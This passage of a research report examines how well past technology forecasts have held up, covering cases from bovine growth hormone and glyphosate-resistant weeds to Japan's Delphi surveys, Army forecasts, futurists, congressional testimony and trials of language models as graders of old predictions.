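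Butler and Henriques reached their more favorable verdict by comparing the 63 percent with 58.6 percent. But the 58.6 percent is also a prediction, from a statistical model they fitted to the later survey. In the sample they used for that model, only 48 percent of farmers had ever used the hormone. Their earlier surveys had produced a better forecast in 1993, the last year before the hormone went on sale, when 30.1 percent of farmers said they would use it. Four or five years later, 27.7 percent were using it. The 63 percent came from a model built on answers from 1987 to 1990, before many farmers had changed their minds. In 1988, 55 percent had said they would use the hormone.

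In *Methodologies for ex ante projections of adoption rates for agbiotech products*, Lesser, Bernard and Billah (1999) conclude from the hormone's history that surveys of likely users can give reasonable forecasts, but that profit matters a great deal and is hard to predict.

### Small dairy farms

Opponents' main fear was that the hormone would ruin small farms. In *Bovine Growth Hormone*, the campaign organisation ETC Group listed the "loss of 25-30% of dairy farmers" among the hormone's effects but gave no date. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated probabilities by simulating a 52-cow dairy in Minnesota 50 times, with random prices and yields, over the ten years from 1983. The farm survived in 74 percent of the runs, and in 22 percent if the government stopped supporting milk prices.

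These probabilities can't be scored fairly, even with records for hundreds of such farms. The simulation assumed that the largest dairies would start using the hormone in 1987, but the hormone didn't go on sale until after the ten years had ended.

Fallert, McGuckin and colleagues (1987), who worked for or with the Department of Agriculture, were more restrained in *bST and the Dairy Industry*. They were the source of the 70 percent adoption forecast, but they thought the hormone would only reinforce existing trends. If price supports followed the law at the time, they expected the number of dairy farms to fall by 12 to 14 percent between 1989 and 1996, with or without the hormone.

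The forecasters were probably right that the hormone would make little difference to farm numbers, but they badly underestimated how many farms would close. Their forecast implies a loss of about 2 percent of farms a year. According to *The adoption of technologies, management practices, and production systems*, the number of farms fell by 66 percent between 1991 and 2010. That is about 5.5 percent a year.

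Far more than 30 percent of dairy farms disappeared, but that doesn't make ETC Group's forecast correct, because a product that added at most a few percent to the milk supply can't have caused most of the losses. Wisconsin lost about a quarter of its dairy farms between 1994 and 1999, and Barham and colleagues attribute this mainly to other factors, especially the retirement of older farmers with small herds.

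### Weeds and glyphosate

Glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup, kills most plants by blocking an enzyme they need. In 1996 the company began selling soybeans with a version of the enzyme, found in bacteria, that glyphosate doesn't block. Farmers could then spray a growing crop and kill only the weeds.

Monsanto's scientists forecast the commercial prospects of modified crops fairly well. In *Genetically-Engineered Herbicide Tolerance*, Fraley, Kishore and colleagues (1987) expected the first modified crops by the early 1990s and a "dramatic influence" on weed control by 2000. The first prediction was a few years too early, but farmers planted about 27 million acres of herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 1998.

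Monsanto scientists were wrong about weeds. In *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* (1997), Laura Bradshaw and three colleagues at the company argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate. One of them, Stephen Padgette, had also worked on the 1987 paper. The 1997 forecast included no probability or date. By 2018, the international database of resistant weeds listed 38 glyphosate-resistant species in 37 countries.

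Bradshaw and colleagues relied partly on glyphosate's record. Farmers had used the herbicide widely for about 20 years without a verified case of resistance in the field. But they had mostly sprayed it before sowing or between rows of trees and vines, often alongside other methods of weed control. That record was a poor guide to the new crops, which encouraged farmers to spray the same fields with glyphosate every year. *Evolution In Action*, a later review, finds that resistance appeared where farmers used glyphosate persistently and varied their methods little. The record was also out of date, since researchers had reported resistant ryegrass in Australia in 1996.

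The authors also pointed out that scientists had tried to select resistant plants in the laboratory, with little success. A laboratory can test far fewer plants than farmers spray. Suppose, for illustration, that one weed in a billion is resistant. An experiment on 10 million plants then has about a 1 percent chance of including one. If 27 million acres have 100,000 weeds each, about 2,700 resistant plants are growing among them, and spraying kills their competitors.

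Another argument was that a change to the enzyme that stopped glyphosate from blocking it might also make it work badly, so that the weed would struggle to survive. This was a sensible concern, but Iowa State University Extension reports in *Status and concerns for glyphosate resistance* that goosegrass in Malaysia became resistant through such a change. Weeds can also become resistant without one. Some Palmer amaranth, a serious weed in American cotton, carries dozens of extra copies of the normal gene and makes more of the enzyme than the herbicide can block.

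Finally, Bradshaw and colleagues thought weeds were unlikely to evolve the complicated changes that had been engineered into the resistant crops. But a weed only has to survive glyphosate long enough to produce seed, while Monsanto needed a crop that tolerated it and still gave a full harvest.

Other scientists saw some of these weaknesses at the time. In March 1997, Green Left (*Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup*) reported on a review by the plant scientist Jonathan Gressel, who found fewer obstacles to resistance than people had assumed. The article also reported that many experts were dismissing plans to manage resistance as unnecessary.

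Monsanto had an obvious interest in reassuring farmers, since it sold both the seed and the herbicide. It also had some interest in preventing resistance, which would make both products less valuable. But its American patent on glyphosate was due to expire in 2000, so it had more to gain from quick sales than from keeping the chemical effective for decades. This doesn't prove that the authors were insincere. Their premises were mostly true, but they wrongly concluded that weeds had no other way to become resistant. Reviewers without a stake in the product might have looked harder for one.

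### The National Academies' review

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a rare official attempt to check old claims about a technology. A committee of 20 people spent about two years on the report, checking claims of both harm and benefit against two decades of evidence and more than 900 publications.

To check claims about health, the committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten engineered crops since the 1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten much less of them. It found no pattern suggesting that the crops had caused disease. It also examined animal experiments and the chemical composition of the food, and found no substantiated evidence that food from engineered crops was riskier than food from conventional crops. Comparing whole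 countries can't detect a small effect, and the committee admitted that subtle or long-term harm would be hard to find.

The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, but it called the evolution of resistance in weeds and insects a major agricultural problem. That counts against Bradshaw and colleagues' forecast.

Some promised benefits also fell short. Insect-resistant crops had reduced losses to pests, but national figures for corn, cotton and soybeans didn't show yields growing faster than before. The think tank ITIF, which favours the technology, welcomed the findings on safety but called the treatment of yields "clumsy and confusing" in *U.S. National Academy of Science Reaffirms Safety of GMOs for 11th Time* (2016). The two findings on yields are compatible, because pests might have taken more of the harvest without the new crops, or the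 gains might have been too small to distinguish from those due to breeding and better farming. Deciding between these explanations requires an estimate of what yields would have been without those crops.

The review is a good model for checking claims about a technology, but it can't show whether companies, campaigners or government scientists had the best forecasting record. The committee grouped claims by subject and didn't record who had made each one, when, or with how much confidence. A 2017 report from the Academies dealt with future biotechnology products and didn't extend the review.

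### Errors of alarm and errors of reassurance

These cases are too few, and too famous, to show whether experts are more often too worried or too relaxed. They do suggest that graders will catch the two errors at different rates. A single field of resistant ryegrass is enough to refute a claim that resistance won't evolve, but a claim that an outbreak might happen one day stays open however many years pass without one. A grader who counts only clear failures will therefore tend to judge reassuring forecasts more harshly than warnings.

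A reassuring forecast can also change the outcome, as the Year 2000 warnings did, but for the worse. Farmers who believed that resistance was very unlikely had little reason to rotate herbicides, and using the same one repeatedly made resistance more likely. It is hard to say how much Monsanto's advice contributed, because relying on one cheap herbicide was also the easiest choice.

False alarms can also do harm. Barham and Foltz argue that the fight over bovine growth hormone made approval so expensive that other companies gave up, leaving Monsanto as the only supplier. More farmers might have kept using the hormone if competition had lowered the price.

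The effects of wrong forecasts also differ in how long they last. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA within about two years of issuing them. But farmers can't easily get rid of herbicide-resistant weeds, and by 2016 companies had gone more than 30 years without introducing a herbicide that worked in a new way.

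## How well have government foresight exercises done?

Published success rates for long-range technology forecasts range from 14 percent to more than 80 percent, largely because graders have used very different rules. Some counted a forecast as correct only if the technology arrived close to the predicted year, while others accepted one prototype anywhere in the world or a technology that had only partly arrived. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. Experts seem to have been better at predicting which technologies would arrive than when.

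### Japan's surveys since 1971

Japan has the longest official record. Its government published its first national Delphi survey in 1971 and has repeated it about every five years. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run it since the fifth survey. The RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to help the US Air Force, developed the Delphi survey in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010).

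Experts begin by writing "topics", short statements about something that researchers will explain, develop, put to practical use or bring into general use. One or two thousand other experts then say, in two rounds, when they expect each topic to come true, and the median year becomes the forecast. In 1971, for example, they expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149.

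*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how NISTEP checked the first five surveys. In 2009, twelve expert panels sorted the surveys' topics into "fully realised", "partially realised" and "not realised". The panels put about 70 percent in the first two groups. Yokoo, who works at NISTEP, takes this as a sign that the surveys are fairly reliable.

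The 70 percent looks less impressive when the two groups are separated. The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for each survey about 20 years after experts wrote the topics:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
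| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The surveys look 30 years ahead, so some of these topics weren't due yet, and the share fully realised rises with time. But that share also fell from each survey to the next. The institute points out that later surveys had more topics about general use, which depends on society as well as technology. Panels found those topics hard to judge and often chose "partly". The decline may therefore reflect topics that were harder to grade rather than worse forecasting.

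Information technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did badly. Health, life science and the environment did well only if partly realised topics count.

A second check, the Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The institute's staff looked for press releases and news reports, sent the doubtful topics to NISTEP's network of experts, and held meetings to settle the rest. The realization rate was again about 70 percent.

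### What counts as "partly realised"

By the end of 2009, the panels thought that 13 topics from the 1992 survey had come true more than five years early. These included the development of artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, an explanation of how individuals age, with anti-ageing therapy based on it, and human efforts helping to bring the Earth's heat budget into balance. The panels marked all 13 "partly realised". The heat budget topic seems hard to mark wrong unless nobody made any effort.

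Under the rules of the 2023 check, a topic could count as partly realised if its definition was unclear but it had come true to some extent. This is more lenient than the usual scoring practice, which gives forecasters no credit for vague questions.

The panels also ignored the dates. As Yokoo says, it can be hard to tell exactly when a technology arrived, but the surveys had published the range of years covering the middle half of the experts' answers. A grader could have checked roughly how often the technology arrived before, during or after that range. Without such a check, a forecast whose date was wrong by decades can count as a success.

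In surveys from 1977 to 2009, for example, experts consistently expected a practical method of preventing the spread of cancer in about 15 to 20 years. In 1977, they expected one by 1993. The 1982 survey included the question in two fields, and the answers were 1999 and 2003. The forecasts were 2002 and 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 and 2011 in the 1992 survey. In the ninth survey, in 2009, experts expected the technique by 2023.

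Experts also predicted some advances far too late. In the sixth survey, they predicted that scientists would clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. They had filled in the questionnaire just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Yokoo attributes the error to the use of the median, which hides the views of a far-sighted minority.

NISTEP organised the surveys, convened the panels that graded them in 2009 and commissioned the 2023 check. Its graders reported unfavourable results but had no outside standard to meet. There is no baseline to compare with the 70 percent, because nobody asked how many topics an educated outsider would have expected to come true. The surveys may also have helped some topics come true, since the government uses them to plan research.

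### The US Army's forecasts

In the late 1980s the US Army asked the National Research Council which technologies would matter most to ground warfare in the next century. The council's report, STAR21, came out in 1992. It covered about the next 15 years in most fields and the next 30 in a separate section on research. The Army's chief scientist later wanted to know how well its predictions had held up. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) put that question to senior scientists in Army laboratories.

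The scientists judged STAR21 "about right" on about a quarter of 104 topics. The rest were mostly overestimates of progress, plain errors or developments that the report had missed, in roughly equal numbers. Underestimates were rare. Electromagnetic guns were still about 20 years away, and nobody had made much progress on a special computer language for controlling battles. The most serious omission was the World Wide Web. STAR21 also hardly mentioned handheld satellite navigation receivers, which soldiers were using everywhere by 2008.

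The overall grade was a C, slightly below the average of the scientists' grades for the 19 sections. Ten sections got a B, and the average is 2.4 if a B is worth 3 points, a C 2 and a D 1. But nobody had defined the grades beforehand, and most of the scientists read only the summary volume. Lyons and colleagues found some of the "missed" technologies in other parts of the study.

Even so, this was a better test than Japan's in one respect, because the graders looked for important things the forecasters had left out. Such omissions matter, since a country that prepares only for the technologies on its list can be unprepared for others.

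The scientists also said that they didn't expect to learn anything about their own fields from STAR21, but that it helped them justify their plans and budgets to Army leaders. Forecasters with that purpose have a reason to be optimistic, which may help explain why overestimates were so much more common than underestimates.

Kott and Perconti, then the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much more favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s and had ten senior Army scientists score each one from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), published by the NATO Defense College, they again called this accuracy "respectably high".

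Their study is weak evidence about official foresight, because only one of the five sources was a government project. The others were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book and a thriller by a US Army intelligence officer. The grading was also generous. A forecast counted as entirely true if any advanced country had a tested system, was selling one or was using one experimentally. One forecast from 1996 was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force already had one by then.

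Some of the graders' choices were hard on the forecasters. They deleted caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", and they graded the forecasts two years early. STAR21 would also have looked better if its graders had ignored the Web. But they did not try to count the technologies that everyone had missed, which they admit is a profound limitation.

### Method and time horizon

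The most systematic American work began because the Defense Department wanted a benchmark for new forecasting methods. Carie Mullins and colleagues at the Tauri Group, a consultancy later renamed Bryce, checked about 300 technology forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They tested nine features of a forecast, including its subject and where it was published, and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts in government documents took more interpretation than those from other sources but were right about as often.

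According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead in the consultants' study succeeded, but only 14 percent of the longer ones did. The gap between that 14 percent and Kott and Perconti's own figure of 76 percent is partly due to different definitions of success. The consultants' study required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. If a 1995 forecast said a weapon would exist in 2020, the weapon had to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Kott and Perconti would count the same forecast as a full success even if the weapon appeared in 1999.

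Mullins extended the work in a 2012 report for the department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises it. Analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on trend data again did better than those based on opinion, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess. The published research also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. The analysts found no combination of features that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

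In a third study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, done for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) examined 16 well-known reports, ten of them from governments or international bodies. The reports covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology, and every forecast was for at least ten years ahead. Of the 435 forecasts the analysts could check, 152 (35 percent) succeeded.

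| Report | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* | 28 | 68% |
| UN, urban and rural population to 2000 | 40 | 43% |
| *The Global 2000 Report to the President* | 49 | 37% |
| OECD, *Facing the Future* | 76 | 25% |
| RAND, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out *Global Trends 2015*, from the US National Intelligence Council. The analysts could check only one of its forecasts, and that one failed.

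Expert opinion scored only 16 percent, against 48 percent for quantitative trends. But almost all of the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 report, an early Delphi study, so the comparison is largely between one document and a few others. Some of RAND's forecasts were also odd. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

This time the horizon made little difference. Forecasts for ten years succeeded 34 percent of the time and those for more than 20 years 36 percent. The 30 percent rule probably helps explain this, since it gives a ten-year forecast three years of leeway on either side and a 30-year forecast nine. The wider window may be offsetting lower accuracy in the longer forecasts.

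Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, was disappointed by it. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he concludes that we can learn little from old forecasting exercises, because forecasters were vague, didn't state their confidence, and left no baseline to compare their forecasts with. He finds the random guesses used in these studies unconvincing as a baseline. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in the most prominent exercises, including those who paid for them, had ever checked the forecasts. His pessimism is justified for probabilities and for comparisons between methods. But 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, which is evidence against treating such reports as a timetable.

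### The telephone, seen from the 1970s

In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation paid for a series of "retrospective technology assessments". Historians and social scientists studied what people at the time had foreseen, or could have foreseen, about old technologies such as the transatlantic telegraph cable and city sewers. Officials had begun to demand assessments of new technologies, and the foundation hoped that studying old ones would show what such assessments could achieve.

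*Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) is the best-known study of past predictions about a technology. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected predictions made between 1876 and 1940 about the telephone's effects on business, cities, crime and other areas, and compared them with what happened. The best forecasters combined technical knowledge with a sense of what customers would pay for. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell described a network of wires joining homes, shops and offices through a central exchange. A year later William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys.

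Preece knew the technology well but seems to have gone wrong by assuming that the telephone would only replace an existing service at existing prices. Bell was trying to raise money, and he and his partners then built much of what he had described, so his forecast was partly a business plan. Inventors whose plans failed are less likely to have left a record. Pool's graders also knew the outcomes, which may have made the good predictions look more reasonable than they did in 1878. The study is more useful for suggesting why forecasts succeed than for measuring how often they do.

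### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technology. Over the next two decades, the office produced about 750 reports and papers on subjects from acid rain to genetic testing. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans oversaw it. The reports usually set out options and their likely consequences without recommending one. This helped the office stay on good terms with both parties but left fewer clear predictions to score.

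Some of its predictions were clear enough to check, including the milk forecast that proved more than a third too high. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, and judged the prospect of a near-perfect defence too remote to guide national policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office refused. Forty years later the United States has no such shield, so Carter's judgment has held up well. But two cases are too few to calculate an accuracy rate for 750 publications, and nobody seems to have calculated one.

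The Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995 for political reasons. Republicans had won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The office cost a little over $20 million a year. Critics said it was slow and that other agencies could do its work, while its defenders, including some Republicans, said it saved far more than it cost. Neither side had a record of how often the office had been right. A good record might not have saved it, but would have given its defenders stronger evidence than testimonials.

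Its successors don't appear to check the accuracy of their forecasts either. The Government Accountability Office set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. It reports how many of its recommendations agencies adopt, which measures influence rather than accuracy. In Britain, the Government Office for Science has published reviews one year after some of its Foresight projects. These also measure influence, since they mostly describe what departments did with the findings, and one year is far too soon to check a forecast for 2050.

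### "The Year 2000" and the famous futurists

Private forecasters offer a rough comparison. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight technologists and futurists grade the list, and the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

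That is a poor result for events described as "very likely". If the phrase meant 80 percent, about 80 of the 100 should have come true. The futurist Andy Hines wondered why the panel had found such low accuracy, so he graded the list himself and got similar results. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the book under the stricter rule about dates, and 12 succeeded.

In an Open Philanthropy review, Muehlhauser looked at the panel's individual scores. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and widespread business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. The panellists disagreed widely when grading the same list, so a different panel could have produced a noticeably different total.

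The programmer Dan Luu scored well-known futurists and gave much lower marks. Michio Kaku, a physicist, got 3 percent. John Naisbitt, who based his forecasts on newspapers, was too vague to score, though Luu thinks he probably understood the big picture better than almost all the others. It isn't fair to compare these scores with the higher ones for government exercises, because Luu chose people who were famous for predicting the future, and making bold claims helps people become famous for that.

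### Why computing forecasts did better

Several graders agree that forecasts about computing and communications are more accurate than most. Albright's panel put their accuracy at about 80 percent. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for military technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. In 1976, the historian George Wise also found wide differences between fields. According to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the share of forecasts he found to be right ranged from 18 percent for housing to 78 percent for the best field.

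Albright suggests that computers were already becoming cheaper and more powerful at a steady rate by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This fits the finding that trend data beat opinion. But a government can use a trend in processing speed only to estimate roughly how powerful machines will be in 15 years, not to predict what people will do with them. STAR21's forecasters, for example, correctly expected much faster computers but missed the Web, search engines and the spread of personal computers.

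### If foresight isn't meant to predict

Many people who run foresight exercises would object to this scoring. They say the purpose is to prepare for several possible futures, bring researchers and officials together, and agree on priorities. Kott and Perconti cite two specialists in the Delphi method, Gene Rowe and George Wright, who suggest that the consensus reached during the process may be worth more than an accurate forecast. Cuhls (2016) describes a move in this direction in Japan, from surveys towards workshops and networking.

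This argument has some merit, since a ministry that prepares for a flood, a drought and a mild year hasn't made two mistakes when the mild year comes. But Japan still asks experts for dates. The invitation to its twelfth survey, NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査(デルファイ調査・第1回アンケート)へのご協力のお願い* (2024), asked them when each of about 836 topics would come true, how important it was and what Japan should do about it. The report came out in March 2026, and the topic rated most important was recycling more of the materials used to make batteries, according to the science journalist Koiwai (2026). NISTEP can reasonably say that the ratings of importance aren't predictions, but the dates are. It also can't reasonably cite the 70 percent as proof of reliability and then call accuracy irrelevant.

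A grader could also test how well an exercise prepared people, starting with its coverage. Some years after the exercise, people who haven't read it would list the developments that mattered most, and the grader would count how many it had mentioned. An exercise that mentioned everything would get full marks, so the grader should also count the items that came to nothing. C. S. Peirce's measure for tornado forecasts, which subtracts the false alarm rate from the hit rate, would work for this.

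It is harder to find out whether an exercise changed any decisions. *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making* (Yoda, 2010) used interviews and a survey to ask experts who had taken part in five Japanese exercises what effect the exercises had on policy. Participants know things that outsiders don't, but they have a reason to believe their time was well spent. Budgets would be better evidence. A ministry could record its spending plans before an exercise and compare them with the plans it adopts afterwards.

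A foresight exercise can change plans without improving them, so a comparison group would help. Suppose a ministry has 40 research programmes and can afford a full foresight exercise for 20 of them. It could choose the 20 at random. Ten years later, reviewers who don't know which programmes were chosen could judge how well each of the 40 had coped with events. With so few programmes, the comparison could detect only a large effect. But the ministry has to leave out half of them anyway, so choosing at random would have almost no downside.

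## Has expert testimony ever been scored, and can it be done fairly?

It is unclear whether any legislature, agency or researcher has ever systematically scored expert witnesses on technology. The best-documented attempts to grade old predictions cover science-fiction writers, futurists and people arguing on an internet forum. Historians sometimes grade a single witness, as Ithiel de Sola Pool's team did with William Preece's testimony on the telephone. Legislators do it too, but they tend to pick famous mistakes, which don't show how often experts are wrong. At a Senate hearing on AI in 2023, for example, Richard Blumenthal quoted the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933.

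The methods used to score predictions in old books and forum posts would also work on testimony. Some of the scores would be clear, but many would be disputed, because witnesses rarely predict anything precisely enough to check.

### Why testimony is hard to score

Witnesses seldom give probabilities, and their time ranges can be so wide that a grader could not mark them wrong for decades. In *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the 2023 hearing, the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that human-level AI could be "within a few years or decades".

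The parties on a committee also choose the witnesses, often because they know what a witness will say. Both sides of the net neutrality fight could find an economist to support them. Eddie Bernice Johnson, chair of the U.S. House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, complained in the committee's *Experts Needed* (2020) that much of what Congress hears from outsiders comes from people "with a particular point of view". An average score for witnesses would therefore partly measure how committees pick them, so a low score wouldn't show that experts in general forecast badly.

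American law punishes witnesses who knowingly make false statements to Congress, but not those who sincerely make bad forecasts. Witnesses are therefore careful about facts. When a senator asked Dario Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned, he guessed "low double digits" and said he would need to follow up. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg promised similar follow-ups in 2018, and the U.S. Senate printed his company's later answers in the hearing record. A committee could do the same for forecasts by writing to witnesses five years later and printing their replies.

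### How to grade old text

Graders can disagree wildly about the same person. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and got 7 percent. A careful procedure can't remove such disagreements, but it can show where they come from. For testimony, it might go like this:

1. Choose the witnesses by a rule, such as everyone who testified to one committee about social media between 2015 and 2020. Choosing people who are famous for being right or wrong would decide the result in advance.
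2. Collect everything they told the committee, including written statements, spoken remarks and answers to follow-up questions.
3. Extract every claim about the future, and keep the surrounding paragraph.
4. Give each claim a date. If the witness gave none, record that rather than inventing one.
5. Rate how difficult the prediction was when the witness made it, using only documents from that time.
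6. Write down what would count as right, wrong or unclear before looking up the outcome.
7. Have two people grade each claim separately, without knowing who made it.
8. Publish the claims, the grades, the evidence and the disagreements.

Blind grading won't always work, because graders who follow technology will recognise the words of a witness as famous as Zuckerberg. But they could still grade less famous witnesses without knowing whether each one came from a company, a campaign group or a university.

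The two graders also need a measure of agreement that allows for luck. One common choice is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of claims on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each grader marks 70 of 100 claims correct and they agree on 80. If they had assigned those grades at random, they would still have agreed on about 58 claims (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). Kappa is then 0.22/0.42, or 0.52, which is much weaker agreement than the 80 percent figure suggests.

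### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy, applied several of these steps to predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Its client was Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky explains that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for being right about it. He chose these three because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction.

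Arb left out fiction and gathered 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, which it searched by computer and by hand. When a prediction had no date, Arb usually assigned it the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Graders marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead and counts those rated 4 or 5 as "difficult". Both percentages leave out ambiguous predictions.

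| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Share right, difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions impressive, Heinlein's poor and Clarke's somewhere in between.

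Asimov's share of correct predictions is 35 percent if all the ambiguous cases count as wrong and 56 percent if they all count as right. The difficulty ratings also look doubtful, since Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on the rest. That could be luck, as the numbers are small. But the graders rated difficulty decades later, and it is hard to judge what was surprising in 1964 once the technology has become familiar.

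Karnofsky admits that there was no baseline forecast to compare with these scores. He also had a stake in the result, because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and readers had objected that nobody can predict so far ahead. He didn't ask Arb to record how confident the authors were, so the study can't show whether they were overconfident.

Arb handled disputes well. It published its data and offered $5 for each entry that a reader persuaded it to change. One reader objected that Arb had rated a Heinlein prediction correct, although Heinlein had described a single electronic "brain" controlling every aircraft on a continent. Arb's data collector agreed to change the rating to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was plainly wrong. They also disagreed about Heinlein's remark that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front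 door, cash on delivery. The collector took this as a forecast of cheap commercial trips, while the reader thought it meant that the technology would exist if somebody paid for it. Both had looked at the context, and both readings are defensible.

### Grading by language model

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, which is a lot for scoring three authors' predictions, so people have tried to automate it. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, tested language models on one newspaper article by Asimov, in which Arb had found 14 predictions. In a run Spicer considered typical, the model found ten of those and gave seven of them the same score as Arb, reproducing half of Arb's results. The more consistent of the two models Spicer tried found 12 to 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run.

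Arb's graders made mistakes too, so a model score that matches theirs could still be wrong. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so agreement on a new text might be lower.

In a later trial, the model had no web access and graded predictions from a story written in 2021 about the future of AI. On a scale from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right), its grades differed from a human's by 0.75 on average. For the two years it graded, the human had marked 12 predictions right, five ambiguous and two wrong, so calling every prediction ambiguous would have given an average difference of 0.74. The model also graded a prediction about 2030 as if that year had already happened. It was better at finding predictions than at grading them, and found two that the human had missed. Newer models can search for evidence and should do better, but each one needs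 to be compared with human graders again.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy worked on a larger scale in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025). He had a model read 930 discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The model described what had happened since and graded commenters from A+ to F. This took about an hour and cost $58, or about six cents a discussion. Karpathy enjoyed the results but reported no error rate and no check against human graders.

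The top grades often went to something other than forecasting. In Karpathy's *Hall of Fame*, which ranks commenters by average grade, one person got an A+ for a "clear-eyed" explanation of the strengths of two programming languages. Under the same grading, a witness who explained a technology well but predicted its effects badly could get a high grade.

Karpathy told the model to use hindsight, which suits a project meant for fun. In a serious one, hindsight can distort the grading. A model that knows how things turned out may extract only the predictions that came true. It may also interpret a vague phrase to fit the outcome, or rate a correct prediction as easier than it was. Human graders have the same weakness, but you can find people who don't know how an obscure market or standard turned out. A model has probably read about it in training, and telling it to ignore the outcome won't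 reliably work.

Dividing the work between two models helps. One, trained only on text from before the outcome, could extract the claims and write the resolution criteria. The other could then look up what happened and apply the criteria. A grader can also measure the effect of hindsight directly by asking a model to turn a phrase such as "substantial risk" into a probability, telling it in half the runs that the event happened and in the other half that it didn't. If the average is 40 percent in the first group and 15 percent in the second, knowing the outcome is affecting how the model interprets the phrase.

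### Facebook and hate speech, April 2018

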